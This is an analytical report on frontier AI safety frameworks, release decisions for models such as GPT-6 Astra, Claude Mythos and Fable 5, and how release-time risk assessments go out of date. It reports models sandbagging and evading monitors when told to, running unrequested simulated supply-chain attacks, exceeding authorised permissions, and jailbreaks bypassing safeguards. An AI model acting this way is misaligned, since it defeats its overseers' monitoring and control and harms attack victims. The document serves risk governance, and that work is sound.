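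When OpenAI deploys a model externally, it adds protection against misuse by customers. External deployment also greatly increases the number of users, so rare failures are more likely to happen somewhere.

This arrangement fits the evidence from July much better than a single decision at launch. The UK AI Security Institute likewise concluded in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development, and that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices for managing them. But OpenAI expects that requiring stronger evidence of alignment throughout training will slow its releases, according to ITHome.

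OpenAI also has less evidence when it reviews a model before internal use than when it reviews one before release, because employees' everyday work with a model is a major source of evidence about how it behaves. It can reduce this problem by starting with a small group of employees and limited permissions, much as it does with customers.

### The missing rewrite of the framework

In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to rewrite its Preparedness Framework. By mid-November, OpenAI did not appear to have published the new version. The latest posts on its *Safety* news page on 10 November did not include it, although OpenAI could have published it elsewhere on its site. In September, the company was still working on a separate framework to codify its safety-case practices.

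Until a new version of the framework appears, OpenAI's most detailed commitments on training and internal use are in blog posts and announcements, which gives them weaker standing than the framework's own rules. The Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the framework, and OpenAI promises to investigate employees' reports that the company has violated it. Neither protection would clearly apply if OpenAI shortened a review or switched off a monitor that it had described only in a blog post.

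## Models delayed, restricted or cancelled in 2025 and 2026

GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach OpenAI's Critical level. At that level, version 2 of the Preparedness Framework (April 2025) restricts development as well as release. OpenAI released the model less than four weeks after concluding that it might have reached that level, and withheld its strongest hacking functions from most users. The company held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, for a reason that its written thresholds don't cover.

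### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI reached its preliminary finding on the evening of 6 August 2026 and published it the next day. The table lists the findings alongside what the company did about development and release.

| Date (2026) | Finding on cybersecurity | Development | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Cannot rule out Critical | Astra work that fails the new security requirements stops, the rest continues | None |
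| 18 August | May be Critical | Many Astra workloads still paused, largest planned training run on hold | None |
| 28 August | May be Critical | The large run, for future versions of Astra, restarts | None |
| 1 September | Critical | Some smaller experimental runs still on hold | OpenAI declares the safeguards sufficient |
| 3 September | Critical | No change announced | Rollout begins, with advanced cyber functions restricted |

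#### The instruction to halt development

OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level in cybersecurity until it has specified standards for safeguards and security controls adequate for that level. The framework doesn't include those standards. It refers to an appendix of example safeguards for the High level, but the halt is the only instruction in the cybersecurity row for Critical. OpenAI therefore had to write the standards when it already had the model.

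Whether OpenAI complied depends on when the clause took effect. Read formally, it took effect on 1 September, when the company found that Astra had reached Critical. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* stressed that the August finding was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified the model. Because the company announced the classification and the required safeguards on the same day, it never had to halt under the formal reading.

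The earlier date, 7 August, makes more sense. The framework requires extra safeguards during development both for models that have reached Critical and for those that OpenAI forecasts will reach it. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) says the company has treated models as past a threshold when it could not rule that out. If a halt began only after a full assessment, a developer could also keep making a model more dangerous while its experts studied it. On this reading, OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra on 7 August unless it already had a standard, but it stopped only the work that didn't meet its new security requirements.

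OpenAI's best defence is that those requirements were the standard. The clause asks the company to specify safeguards, which it could do without publishing them or finishing the work. On 7 August OpenAI already had a list that included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, encryption of the model's weights and monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent. But most of the list concerns internal security, and the clause also calls for safeguards. OpenAI said only that it had scaled up testing of its safeguards to make sure they suited a model with these abilities.

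The public learned the requirements in stages. On 18 August, OpenAI said it now required stronger isolation for any workload that runs code written by a model, and that it had designed its network controls so that an attacker who took over one workload could not reach the internet from there. The monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the work.

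On 1 September, OpenAI said the safeguards for a model like Astra must "robustly prevent" malicious users from developing exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems, or from carrying out whole attacks on hardened targets. They must also quickly detect and contain harmful actions the model takes by itself, whether it is working for a customer or inside OpenAI.

This is the closest OpenAI came to a general standard for the Critical level, and it contains no figures. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already called the standard for the High level "super vague", because nobody could tell how much assurance would be enough. The same complaint applies to the Critical standard. The 30-minute rule for alerts is much less vague, since an outsider with access to the logs could check whether staff had followed it.

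OpenAI complied with the halt clause only on a lenient reading. It stopped the work it considered unsafe, which was probably the purpose of the clause. But it had almost sixteen months between publishing version 2 and the August finding to write the missing standard. The governance framework of May 2026 was an obvious place for it. That document repeats the definition of Critical as its top tier of cyber risk, but its section on safety mitigations sets no separate requirements for the tier.

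#### Safeguards added before release

OpenAI had to judge that its safeguards "sufficiently minimized" the risk of severe harm before it could release Astra. It first strengthened the model's own refusals. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for hacking requests, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The comparison probably overstates Astra's advantage over earlier models. OpenAI explains in the system card that it built its fixed set of jailbreak prompts to defeat those models, which makes them look weaker than they are in ordinary use. But half of the prompts came from an attack program that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so Astra could not have learned to resist that program's attacks there. The public version also has classifiers that back up the model's refusals, and it refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk.

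OpenAI relies on Astra's training, and on a monitor that can interrupt a task, to guard against misalignment. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), users of ChatGPT or Codex may have to review a flagged action before work continues. For customers who reach the model through the API, the interface for other companies' software, the task stops. Asking the user is sensible when a model has gone beyond its instructions, because the user knows what they wanted. It doesn't protect against a user who wanted the harmful action, so OpenAI also needs the refusals and the classifiers.

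OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, disclosed that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI's testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it also evaded the company's internal monitors in some sabotage tasks.

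OpenAI points out that most of these results come from tests in which people instructed the model to hide, and that Astra otherwise breaks safety rules less often than its predecessor. That is a fair reply about Astra's usual behavior. But OpenAI offers monitoring as the second layer of protection for cases where alignment fails, and a misaligned model is the kind most likely to hide, so both layers could fail together.

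#### A staged release

In a staged release, a developer opens a model to a small group first and widens access later. OpenAI restricted Astra's internal use for an initial period before making it widely available to employees as a coding agent. It also gave a small group of external testers access to the model's advanced cybersecurity functions, and planned to extend that access through Daybreak Blue, its access scheme for defensive security work.

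Other customers got a more limited version, which helps with defensive tasks such as reviewing code for security flaws but blocks the creation of exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. On 5 November, nine weeks after the rollout began, OpenAI announced a separate cybersecurity product called GPT-6 Cyber.

A staged release lets a developer find problems while few people have access to the model. AI Lab Watch similarly argues that a developer can withdraw a model that customers use only through its servers, and that small-scale misuse of such a model will probably be noticed before anyone manages something larger. This is persuasive for attacks that need the model at every step, but less so for exploits, because an attacker who has a working exploit can keep using it after the developer closes their account. Developers should therefore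 be strict about who can use a model to create exploits.

#### Conflicting tests of Astra's conduct

OpenAI based part of its case for releasing Astra on a test modelled on the Hugging Face break-in. The test used the hardest tasks in ExploitGym and added security infrastructure as bait, which the model could attack instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, attacked this infrastructure in 56% of tests. OpenAI reported that Astra never attacked it.

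AISI published a comparison on 28 September that pointed the other way. The Next Web, in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), reported that a pre-release version of Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people's systems depend on. The attacks were simulated, their targets were outside the task, and OpenAI's cyber classifiers were off.

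These figures count completed attacks, whereas OpenAI counted attempts. Two models that each try an attack in 30% of runs are equally willing, but if one always succeeds and the other succeeds one time in five, they complete attacks in 30% and 6% of runs. Some or all of the gap AISI found could therefore come from Astra's greater skill, though this would hardly matter to the victim of a real attack.

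Customers use Astra with the classifiers and the monitor switched on, so AISI's figure is not an estimate of how it behaves for them. In AISI's hacking simulations, a clear instruction to stay off the internet also almost eliminated attacks on outside projects. But AISI's figure is still a strong reason not to generalise from the zero in OpenAI's bait test. OpenAI had partly conceded this on 9 September, six days after the release, when it revised the system card to add that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

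#### The length and cause of the delay

OpenAI said that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks. It gave no original release date, so outsiders can't calculate the exact delay. The rollout began 27 days after OpenAI announced the preliminary finding, so the finding can't have delayed the release by much more than that. The two-week training pause after the Hugging Face incident affected some of Astra's training and may have added to the total delay.

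The framework was only one cause. OpenAI paused training after the break-in, before it had any findings about Astra, and version 2 did not clearly require the pause. Free Press Journal reports that the company described its August changes as part of a wider tightening of standards, not solely as a response to the break-in.

The framework's clearest effect came on 7 August, when OpenAI responded to the finding by extending monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. The limits on advanced hacking functions also follow from the framework's requirement for safeguards against misuse. But a company without a framework might still have imposed them after its models had broken into other organisations that summer.

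### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026. It dropped that plan because, during internal tests, the model sometimes did things it was not authorised to do, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its "most aligned model to date", partly for staying within its authorised scope.

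No capability threshold in version 2 covers this fault, because the thresholds concern what a model can do, such as finding unknown flaws in software, and the fault lay in how GPT-6.1 Astra tended to behave. The framework lists two related subjects, acting for long periods without direction and undermining safeguards, but only as research areas without thresholds.

Version 2 does deal with alignment in another way. If a model reaches High or Critical in any tracked capability, OpenAI calls for a report on its safeguards against misalignment. A successor to GPT-6 Astra would almost certainly be at least High in cybersecurity, so OpenAI would have had to make the case that the model was unlikely to cause severe harm by itself. It could have argued any of the following:

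- The model can't carry out the harmful task alone.
- It applies human values consistently, even in new situations.
- It follows instructions consistently, even vague ones, and those instructions rule out the harm.
- People and other AI systems oversee it well enough to stop harmful actions.
- It lacks the access or permissions it would need.

The test results would have badly weakened the argument that the model follows instructions. OpenAI could still have tried to justify a release with close oversight or tight permissions. The framework also covers only severe harm, and a model that exceeds its permissions usually does something much less serious, such as changing a file it shouldn't have. OpenAI could probably have released GPT-6.1 Astra without breaking version 2 of the framework, provided its advisers accepted the argument about oversight.

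OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework comes slightly closer. It has tiers for loss of control, most of which OpenAI calls exploratory. A model in the second tier works about as well as an expert human on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, so a habit of exceeding permissions would not be enough to put a model there. But the framework also has a general rule against deploying a model whose residual risk is unacceptable, which could cover almost any reason for holding one back.

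On 18 November, OpenAI gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards, so the decision is for now a delay rather than a cancellation. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, so it was already at least 18 days late.

OpenAI deserves credit for stopping a release over a fault that its thresholds missed. But the decision was easier than it would have been for GPT-6 Astra itself. OpenAI was already selling Astra, so it was only postponing an improvement. In the same month, another model in training had got onto the internet and OpenAI had paused work on its most capable models. Releasing a model known to exceed its permissions would have been hard to defend then, with or without a policy. The case is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if a new flagship model failed the same test when there had been no recent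 incident.

### Three releases with precautionary safeguards

In three earlier cases, a developer could not show that a model was below a threshold, so it added the safeguards for models above that threshold and released the model.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model crossed its threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but unlike with earlier models, it could not rule this out. Version 2.2 of its policy required the company to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show otherwise, so Anthropic applied stronger filters against weapons-related requests and better security for the weights. Of the cases here, this one has the clearest link between a written rule and what the developer did, because the rule specified what to do when the company was uncertain.

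OpenAI's framework leaves that question to the judgement of its advisory group. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold in biology, OpenAI set out plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and tighter security. A month later, it released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a virtual computer. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the product could give a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon, but treated it as High. Under version 2 of the framework, that decision meant security controls and safeguards against misuse were required before the launch.

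OpenAI took the same approach to cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. It could not rule out that the coding model had reached the High level, so it released the model with the safeguards for that level. OpenAI says it has strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since. For GPT-5.6, for example, it added classifiers that check the model's internal activity for signs of cyber abuse.

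No delay is known for any of the three. This could mean that the policies worked well because developers saw the thresholds coming and had safeguards ready in time. It could also mean that developers settled for whatever safeguards they could finish by the planned date. Outsiders could tell the difference if, before testing a model, companies published the results its safeguards had to achieve. OpenAI's framework has staff set an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, but it doesn't oblige the company to publish those thresholds in advance.

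### Claude Mythos Preview and Meta's Muse

In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations for defensive security work. Version 3.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which had taken effect a few days earlier, did not clearly require this. The policy's promises to delay apply to models that reach the threshold for automated AI research, and hacking ability does not count towards that threshold. Version 3.1 did state that Anthropic remained free to pause in any circumstances, and restricting a model is a milder step than pausing.

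The restriction was probably wise, for the same reason as limiting Astra's exploit-writing. But Anthropic could have offered Mythos Preview to everyone without breaking its promises to delay, so a competitor or customer who relied on the written policy to predict the company's behaviour would have been wrong in this case.

In September 2026, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns (*Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, ETV Bharat, 2026). Under its 2025 framework, Meta had promised not to release a model at its High risk level. "Safety and security" could mean that the Muse model had reached that level, or that it had an ordinary software flaw. Zuckerberg mentioned the delay while suggesting that the industry did not need a general slowdown, so he had a reason to present Meta as careful enough already.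 He gave no date, risk threshold or test result, so his statement is only weak evidence that the framework caused the delay.

### The seven cases compared

| Model | Did the written policy require action? | Outcome | Known delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Yes | Release with added safeguards | None |
| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | Yes, once OpenAI treated it as High | Release with added safeguards | None |
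| GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | Yes, once OpenAI treated it as High | Release with added safeguards | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | No clear requirement | Restricted access | No general release at launch |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Yes | Added safeguards, restricted cyber functions and delay | Several weeks |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (planned for October 2026) | Unclear | Delay | Still held back on 18 November |
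| Muse model (2026) | Unclear | Delay | Not established |

Four of the seven cases ended in a release with added safeguards, two involved restricted access, and three involved a delay. Astra is in all three groups. No developer is known to have permanently cancelled a model because of its policy.

Where a written policy clearly applied to a model, the developer released it after a delay of several weeks at most. Developers kept two models, Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra, from the general public on their own initiative, and no threshold clearly required them to. So far, the thresholds have mainly determined which safeguards a model gets. Decisions to withhold a model for longer have depended on executives' judgement, which may be good but which outsiders can't predict from the policies.

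This is partly how the policies are meant to work. A developer that prepares safeguards early should rarely have to hold a model back, so a long delay would suggest poor preparation. But a developer with very lax standards would also release its models promptly, and seven cases are far too few to tell the two apart.

#### Why the worst mistakes would be missing

Published cases are also a biased sample, because they include only those in which a developer noticed a danger. If a developer's tests miss a danger, the developer releases the model as usual and nobody records a decision about a threshold.

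Suppose a company builds 40 models, and four of them are too dangerous to release without extra safeguards. Its tests identify three of the four, or 75%, and it releases the fourth with ordinary safeguards. The public record will then contain only the three cases in which the company found a danger and dealt with it, so its tests will appear to have caught every dangerous model. Outsiders would learn of the mistake only if the fourth model caused visible harm and somebody traced the harm back to it.

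OpenAI's unreleased research model shows that developers sometimes underestimate their models. OpenAI had not been monitoring it, and the public learned of the mistake because the model broke into another company. ITPro reported that the State of California's lawsuit alleges 80 incidents. These are so far only allegations, but if they are true, the well-known cases are a small part of what has gone wrong. An incident during research is also different from a bad decision to release a model.

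The record can also omit models that developers stopped out of caution. A developer may abandon a dangerous model before naming it or setting a release date, and then has no reason to announce the decision. Counting published cases therefore can't show how often developers stop a model or how often they should have. To know this, outsiders would need a list of every model a company had assessed, including those it found to be below the thresholds, and later evidence on whether each finding was correct.

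## Why an assessment made at release goes out of date

Before releasing a model, a developer assesses one version of it, with particular tools, safeguards and users, given the other models and defences that exist at the time. All of these can change after launch, so the assessment would go out of date even if the tests were perfectly accurate.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers set a limit on risk and stay below it "at all times". With a fixed limit, a more capable model needs better safeguards. If a model becomes more capable after release, safeguards that were adequate at launch may no longer be enough, even if they work as well as before.

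### Changes to the system

People can get much more out of a released model without retraining it. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to work out by experimenting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for Astra from the same day in September 2026, each obtained with a different harness, the software that connects a model to the games. With the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and it scored 62.7%. The other harness preserved Astra's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarized long histories, and Astra scored 99.9%, at a cost of about $19,000 instead of $26,000. At the "low" setting for reasoning effort, Astra scored 17.5% with the standard harness and 98.0% with the other.

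The difference between the two scores measures how much Astra's performance depends on the surrounding software, which customers can change at any time. Both scores date from the same day, so they are not evidence that Astra improved over time.

OpenAI had found the same effect in an older model. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the company switched on two similar memory settings. ChatGPT and Codex already used both, so the lower score understated what the model could do for customers from the start. OpenAI had an interest in blaming the harness for a poor result, but ARC Prize's later figures for Astra support its explanation. Neither result measures how much a better harness would help someone build a weapon.

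The evidence on hacking is more direct. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, describes researchers spending two weeks refining the instructions and tools in the scaffold around a leading model. The model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The best scaffold also needed only about 13% as many tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes) as an unoptimised one to reach a 25% success rate. An attacker who pays by the token could therefore make nearly eight times as many attempts for the same money.

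In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues surveyed inexpensive additions that can improve a model after training. They estimated that most of these improved test results as much as using five times the training computation would. AISI saw a similar effect on SWE-bench, a collection of software engineering tasks. In late 2024, the best outside scaffolds achieved a success rate almost 40% higher than the strongest model did with a basic scaffold. New models with basic scaffolds typically failed to match the previous generation's best agent. The gap between the best and basic scaffolds has since narrowed, though AISI could not tell whether scaffolds now matter less or the test had become too easy to show a difference.

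A model can also solve tasks more reliably when it is allowed to use more tokens per attempt. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. If prices fall, more attackers will be able to afford those longer runs.

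#### Two versions of Claude Mythos Preview

Developers also change the model, sometimes while keeping its name. AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on a cyber range, a simulated company network. Taking over the network requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A later checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model did so in 6 of 10.

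Ten attempts per version is a small sample. If the two versions were equally able, a standard statistical test gives about an 18% chance of a gap this large in the newer version's favour. But the newer version also completed a second range that the earlier one had failed to complete, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber tests and found a large difference between the early and later versions of Mythos. The early version was close to GPT-5.5, which was two to three months ahead of the trend in hacking ability. The later version was about seven months ahead, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months.

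Epoch AI identifies the stronger version as the one Anthropic gave its partners in April. The improvement therefore came before release, and AISI's first result came from a weaker model than the partners received. An assessment can already be out of date at release if the developer keeps training the model after testing starts.

A developer can review its own updates before releasing them, and OpenAI's framework requires this for some updates, but a developer can't review every scaffold that a customer writes. When ARC Prize tested Astra with the ability to run code, Astra wrote its own tools for each game, including a maze solver and a program that predicted the movements of patrolling guards. Once a customer lets a model run code, some of the improvement in its performance may therefore come from tools the model writes itself.

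### Changes to the safeguards

Safeguards can become less effective without anyone altering them, because people learn ways around them. AISI has found universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, for every system it has tested. The forbidden information these jailbreaks extract is almost as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would provide.

In two tests of protection against biological misuse, AISI's experts needed 10 minutes to break one system and more than seven hours to break another released six months later. The second system was clearly better defended, but the 10-minute attack used a weakness that was already public, while the seven-hour attack required a new method. The next attacker may only have to copy that method, which would take less time than inventing it.

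These figures measure expert effort in a test, so they cannot be converted into weeks of protection in public use. A smarter model also does not necessarily resist attacks better. AISI found almost no relationship between a model's score on a general science test and its resistance to jailbreaks, and concluded that the developer's investment in safeguards mattered more.

#### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for public use on 9 June 2026, with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to selected organisations for defensive security work.

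Three days later, the US government imposed export controls on both models. It had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. It restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

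The safeguards had failed only partially. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the technique gave access only to routine defensive work that the filters blocked as a precaution. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws and every model it tested could write the same exploit code. This is the company's own account, although it reports that US government researchers who tested the old and new safeguards agreed they were very strong. No one had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by the end of June.

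Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The Decoder noted that it also rejects harmless programming tasks more often. The safeguards that returned in July therefore differed from those Anthropic had assessed for the launch.

Anthropic changed its biology filters again in August, this time to make them less restrictive. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut the number of biology questions passed to a less capable model by about 85% in the company's tests. This did not necessarily make the model less safe, because better filters can reduce false alarms without letting through more dangerous requests. But any estimate of how much dangerous biology work the old filters blocked would need checking again.

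Anthropic has proposed rating a jailbreak by how much ability it adds, how many harmful tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily people can find it. Some of these ratings will change over time. A jailbreak that only specialists know becomes easier to find once somebody posts it online, and it adds less ability once other models can do as much.

### Changes in who uses the model and why

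If safeguards and the share of ill-intentioned users stay the same, doubling the number of users roughly doubles the number of attempts at misuse. For example, if one user in 100,000 seriously tried to misuse a model, the 18.9 million monthly users reported for Claude in early 2026 would include 189 such people. The one-in-100,000 figure is hypothetical, and developers can rarely observe the true share before launch.

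In a staged release, the developer plans to add users over time. Anthropic, for example, intended to extend Mythos 5 from a group of US organisations to more partners in the US and abroad. Evidence that a few vetted security teams use a model responsibly is weak evidence of how a later, more varied group will use it, even if the model stays the same.

Users also become more skilled. In an AISI study, non-experts with access to frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet (plausible range 2.8 to 7.9). In other experiments, novices who interacted more with a model were more likely to succeed at difficult laboratory work. Practice may explain this, but so may persistence, since determined people probably ask more questions. If practice explains some of it, a short study of first-time users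 will understate what the same people could do after a year.

The uses people will find for a model are even harder to anticipate. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, point out that people change their behaviour in response to a system's answers and find uses its developers did not plan for. They cite Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft took offline within a day of its launch in 2016, after users had provoked it into posting abuse. AISI found that more than a third of UK citizens had used AI for emotional support or social interaction. A developer that had tested a model mainly as a coding or research assistant would have little evidence about how it responds to a lonely person.

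Developers could do more to prepare for new uses. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. Even a careful list would have gaps, because a model's abilities depend on the prompts, tools and other software people combine with it.

### Changes in the surroundings

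How much harm a given failure can do depends partly on what other models are available. Anthropic's best argument that the Fable 5 bypass was minor was that older models could do the same work. As attackers gain more models to choose from, a developer's model can add less danger even while the total danger grows.

Open models trail closed ones by only a few months. AISI calls the time between defenders learning of a dangerous ability and attackers being able to use it an "adaptation buffer". Strong safeguards on the leading models can lengthen this buffer, but it eventually ends because developing a model with any given ability gets cheaper over time.

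Defences can improve during the buffer. Epoch AI counted the serious software flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations, including companies that had used Mythos Preview to check their code. The count was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Some of the increase probably reflects spending, since Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the work. Earlier models might also have found many of the same flaws. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of networking software, and raised four false alarms.

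A release assessment may also turn out too pessimistic, because each repaired flaw leaves attackers with one fewer way in. But a repair protects only those who install it, and attackers can learn where to look when a flaw is announced. Mythos Preview's clearest advance was in building exploits for known flaws. Epoch AI expects that if such abilities became widely available, organisations would need to install repairs much faster. Taking a month to update software, which may have been safe before, could then leave a company exposed.

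People also come to depend on a model. AISI reports that users increasingly entrust AI agents with high-stakes work such as transferring assets, so a mistake that would once have produced a bad draft may now lose someone's money. Dependence also makes a model harder to withdraw, because this harms customers who have built their work around it. A developer that counted on withdrawal as a last resort at launch may find a year later that it would do serious damage.

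### A worked example

A short calculation shows how much a change in one of these factors can matter. Here a harmful success is a request for dangerous help that gets past the safeguards. If a is the number of attempts in a month and b is the bypass rate, the share that get through, the expected number of harmful successes in a year is:

a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a₁₂b₁₂

The figures in this table are invented. Attackers make 1,000 attempts a month, and at release 0.1% succeed. In two of the cases, a new jailbreak raises the success rate to 1% after the third month.

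| Case | Months 1–3 | Month 4 | Months 5–12 | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rate stays at 0.1% | 3 | 1 | 8 | 12 |
| It rises to 1% and stays there | 3 | 10 | 80 | 93 |
| It rises to 1%, and the developer repairs the safeguard within a month | 3 | 10 | 8 | 21 |

The developer's measurement at release was correct in all three cases. In the second case, however, the developer would have expected 12 harmful successes over the year based on that measurement, and there were 93.

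Attempts and bypass rates also tend to rise together, since news of a working jailbreak attracts people who want to try it. Suppose there are 400 attempts a month for half a year, with 0.1% succeeding, then 1,600 a month for the other half, with 1% succeeding. That makes about 98 successful bypasses over the year. Multiplying the average number of attempts by the average rate would give only 66, so annual averages can hide much of the danger.

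This calculation treats all successes as equally serious, although one complete set of instructions for a weapon could matter more than a hundred fragments. It leaves out how capable the AI model is and whether the attacker could have got the same help elsewhere. A fuller version would multiply each term by the chance that a success leads to severe harm. The calculation also omits harm that a misaligned AI model causes without any attacker, and it counts the 10 successes in the fourth month only once, although the people who got that help keep it after the repair.

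### How large a safety margin would have to be

Defenders of release decisions can reply that a careful developer expects this and allows for it. Google DeepMind, for example, has planned its tests with a margin since 2024. Whether this works depends on how large the margin has to be.

The margin needed to allow for later gains in ability may be manageable. Suppose a developer treats a model as dangerous once it scores 60% on some test. If later changes could multiply the score by 2.9, as the two settings did for GPT-5.6 Sol, the developer would have to act at about 21%, a level many harmless models might reach. But a developer that tests with its best available software has already captured most of this gain. AISI's improvement of nearly 10 points is a better guide to what remains, and allowing for it would mean acting at about 50%. That is a small reduction, though AISI's improvement came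 from two weeks of work by one team, which is probably less than determined attackers would put in over a year.

Safeguards need a larger margin at release. To keep the second case in the table to 12 harmful successes, the initial bypass rate would have to be about one in 7,750 instead of one in 1,000, assuming the jailbreak still raised the rate tenfold. If the developer repaired the safeguard within a month, one in 1,750 would be enough, which is less than a twofold improvement instead of nearly eightfold.

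A universal jailbreak invalidates this calculation. Suppose that after the third month, 5% of the 1,000 monthly attempts use a method that always works. Those attempts alone produce 50 harmful successes a month, or 450 by the end of the year. Making the original safeguards stricter against ordinary attempts would not reduce that number, because the method bypasses them. A margin can allow for gradual weakening of the safeguards, but the developer has to find and fix the flaw that a universal jailbreak exploits.

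Anthropic gave Fable 5 a safety margin by setting its cyber filters to block many requests that were probably harmless. A jailbreak could then get past the outer part of the protection without reaching anything dangerous, and Anthropic says this happened in June. The margin also meant more refused requests for users, which gives a developer a standing commercial reason to narrow it after launch.

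A margin for changes in a model's surroundings depends on forecasting what other models will be able to do. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that leading models could complete was doubling every eight months, or growing by a factor of 2.8 a year. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, or a factor of 5.9 a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

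## Testing, monitoring and withdrawal after release

A safety margin set at release cannot cover a jailbreak that nobody has invented yet, so a developer has to keep checking its judgement for as long as people use the model. The work runs in a cycle:

1. Collect evidence on how people use the model and what harm it does.
2. Compare the evidence with the assumptions behind the release.
3. Decide whether the risk is still acceptable.
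4. Act on the decision, for example by tightening a filter, closing accounts or withdrawing the model.
5. Check whether the action worked, and record the new assumptions.

Evidence gathered after release can be compared with the developer's assumptions only if the developer wrote them down in a form that evidence could contradict. If it assumed that at most 0.1% of dangerous requests would get past the safeguards, a measured rate of 1% is a clear warning. Almost any result would fit a claim that the safeguards were "robust".

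Under its Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026), OpenAI records why it considers a model's risks acceptable, along with "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". OpenAI does not commit in the framework to publishing those conditions, so outsiders may not know when one has arisen.

People can also disagree about what the evidence means. Vadlamani and colleagues give the example of COMPAS, a program used in US criminal justice to predict who will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica argued that it discriminated against Black defendants because its false alarms fell unevenly across racial groups. The program's developer replied that a given score was equally reliable for every group. The two sides were using different definitions of fairness. An AI developer that chooses its measure of harm before launch can avoid this argument during an incident.

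A risk assessment can fail because it relies on an assumption that nobody noticed. Campos and colleagues give the example of models that can read very long inputs. Testers had worried about the dangerous biology a model learned in training, but such a model can also pick up knowledge from papers that a user gives it, so an assessment that considered only training would need revising.

### Who holds the evidence

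Evidence about a released model falls into three kinds. Integration and usage data cover which products contain the model, how many people use it and what they request. The developer and the cloud companies that resell access hold much of this data. Application-level data cover what happens inside a product built on the model, such as whether nurses follow an AI medical assistant's advice. The company that runs the product usually holds these data. Incident data are records of harm and near misses, and are scattered among victims, hospitals, banks, security firms, police and journalists.

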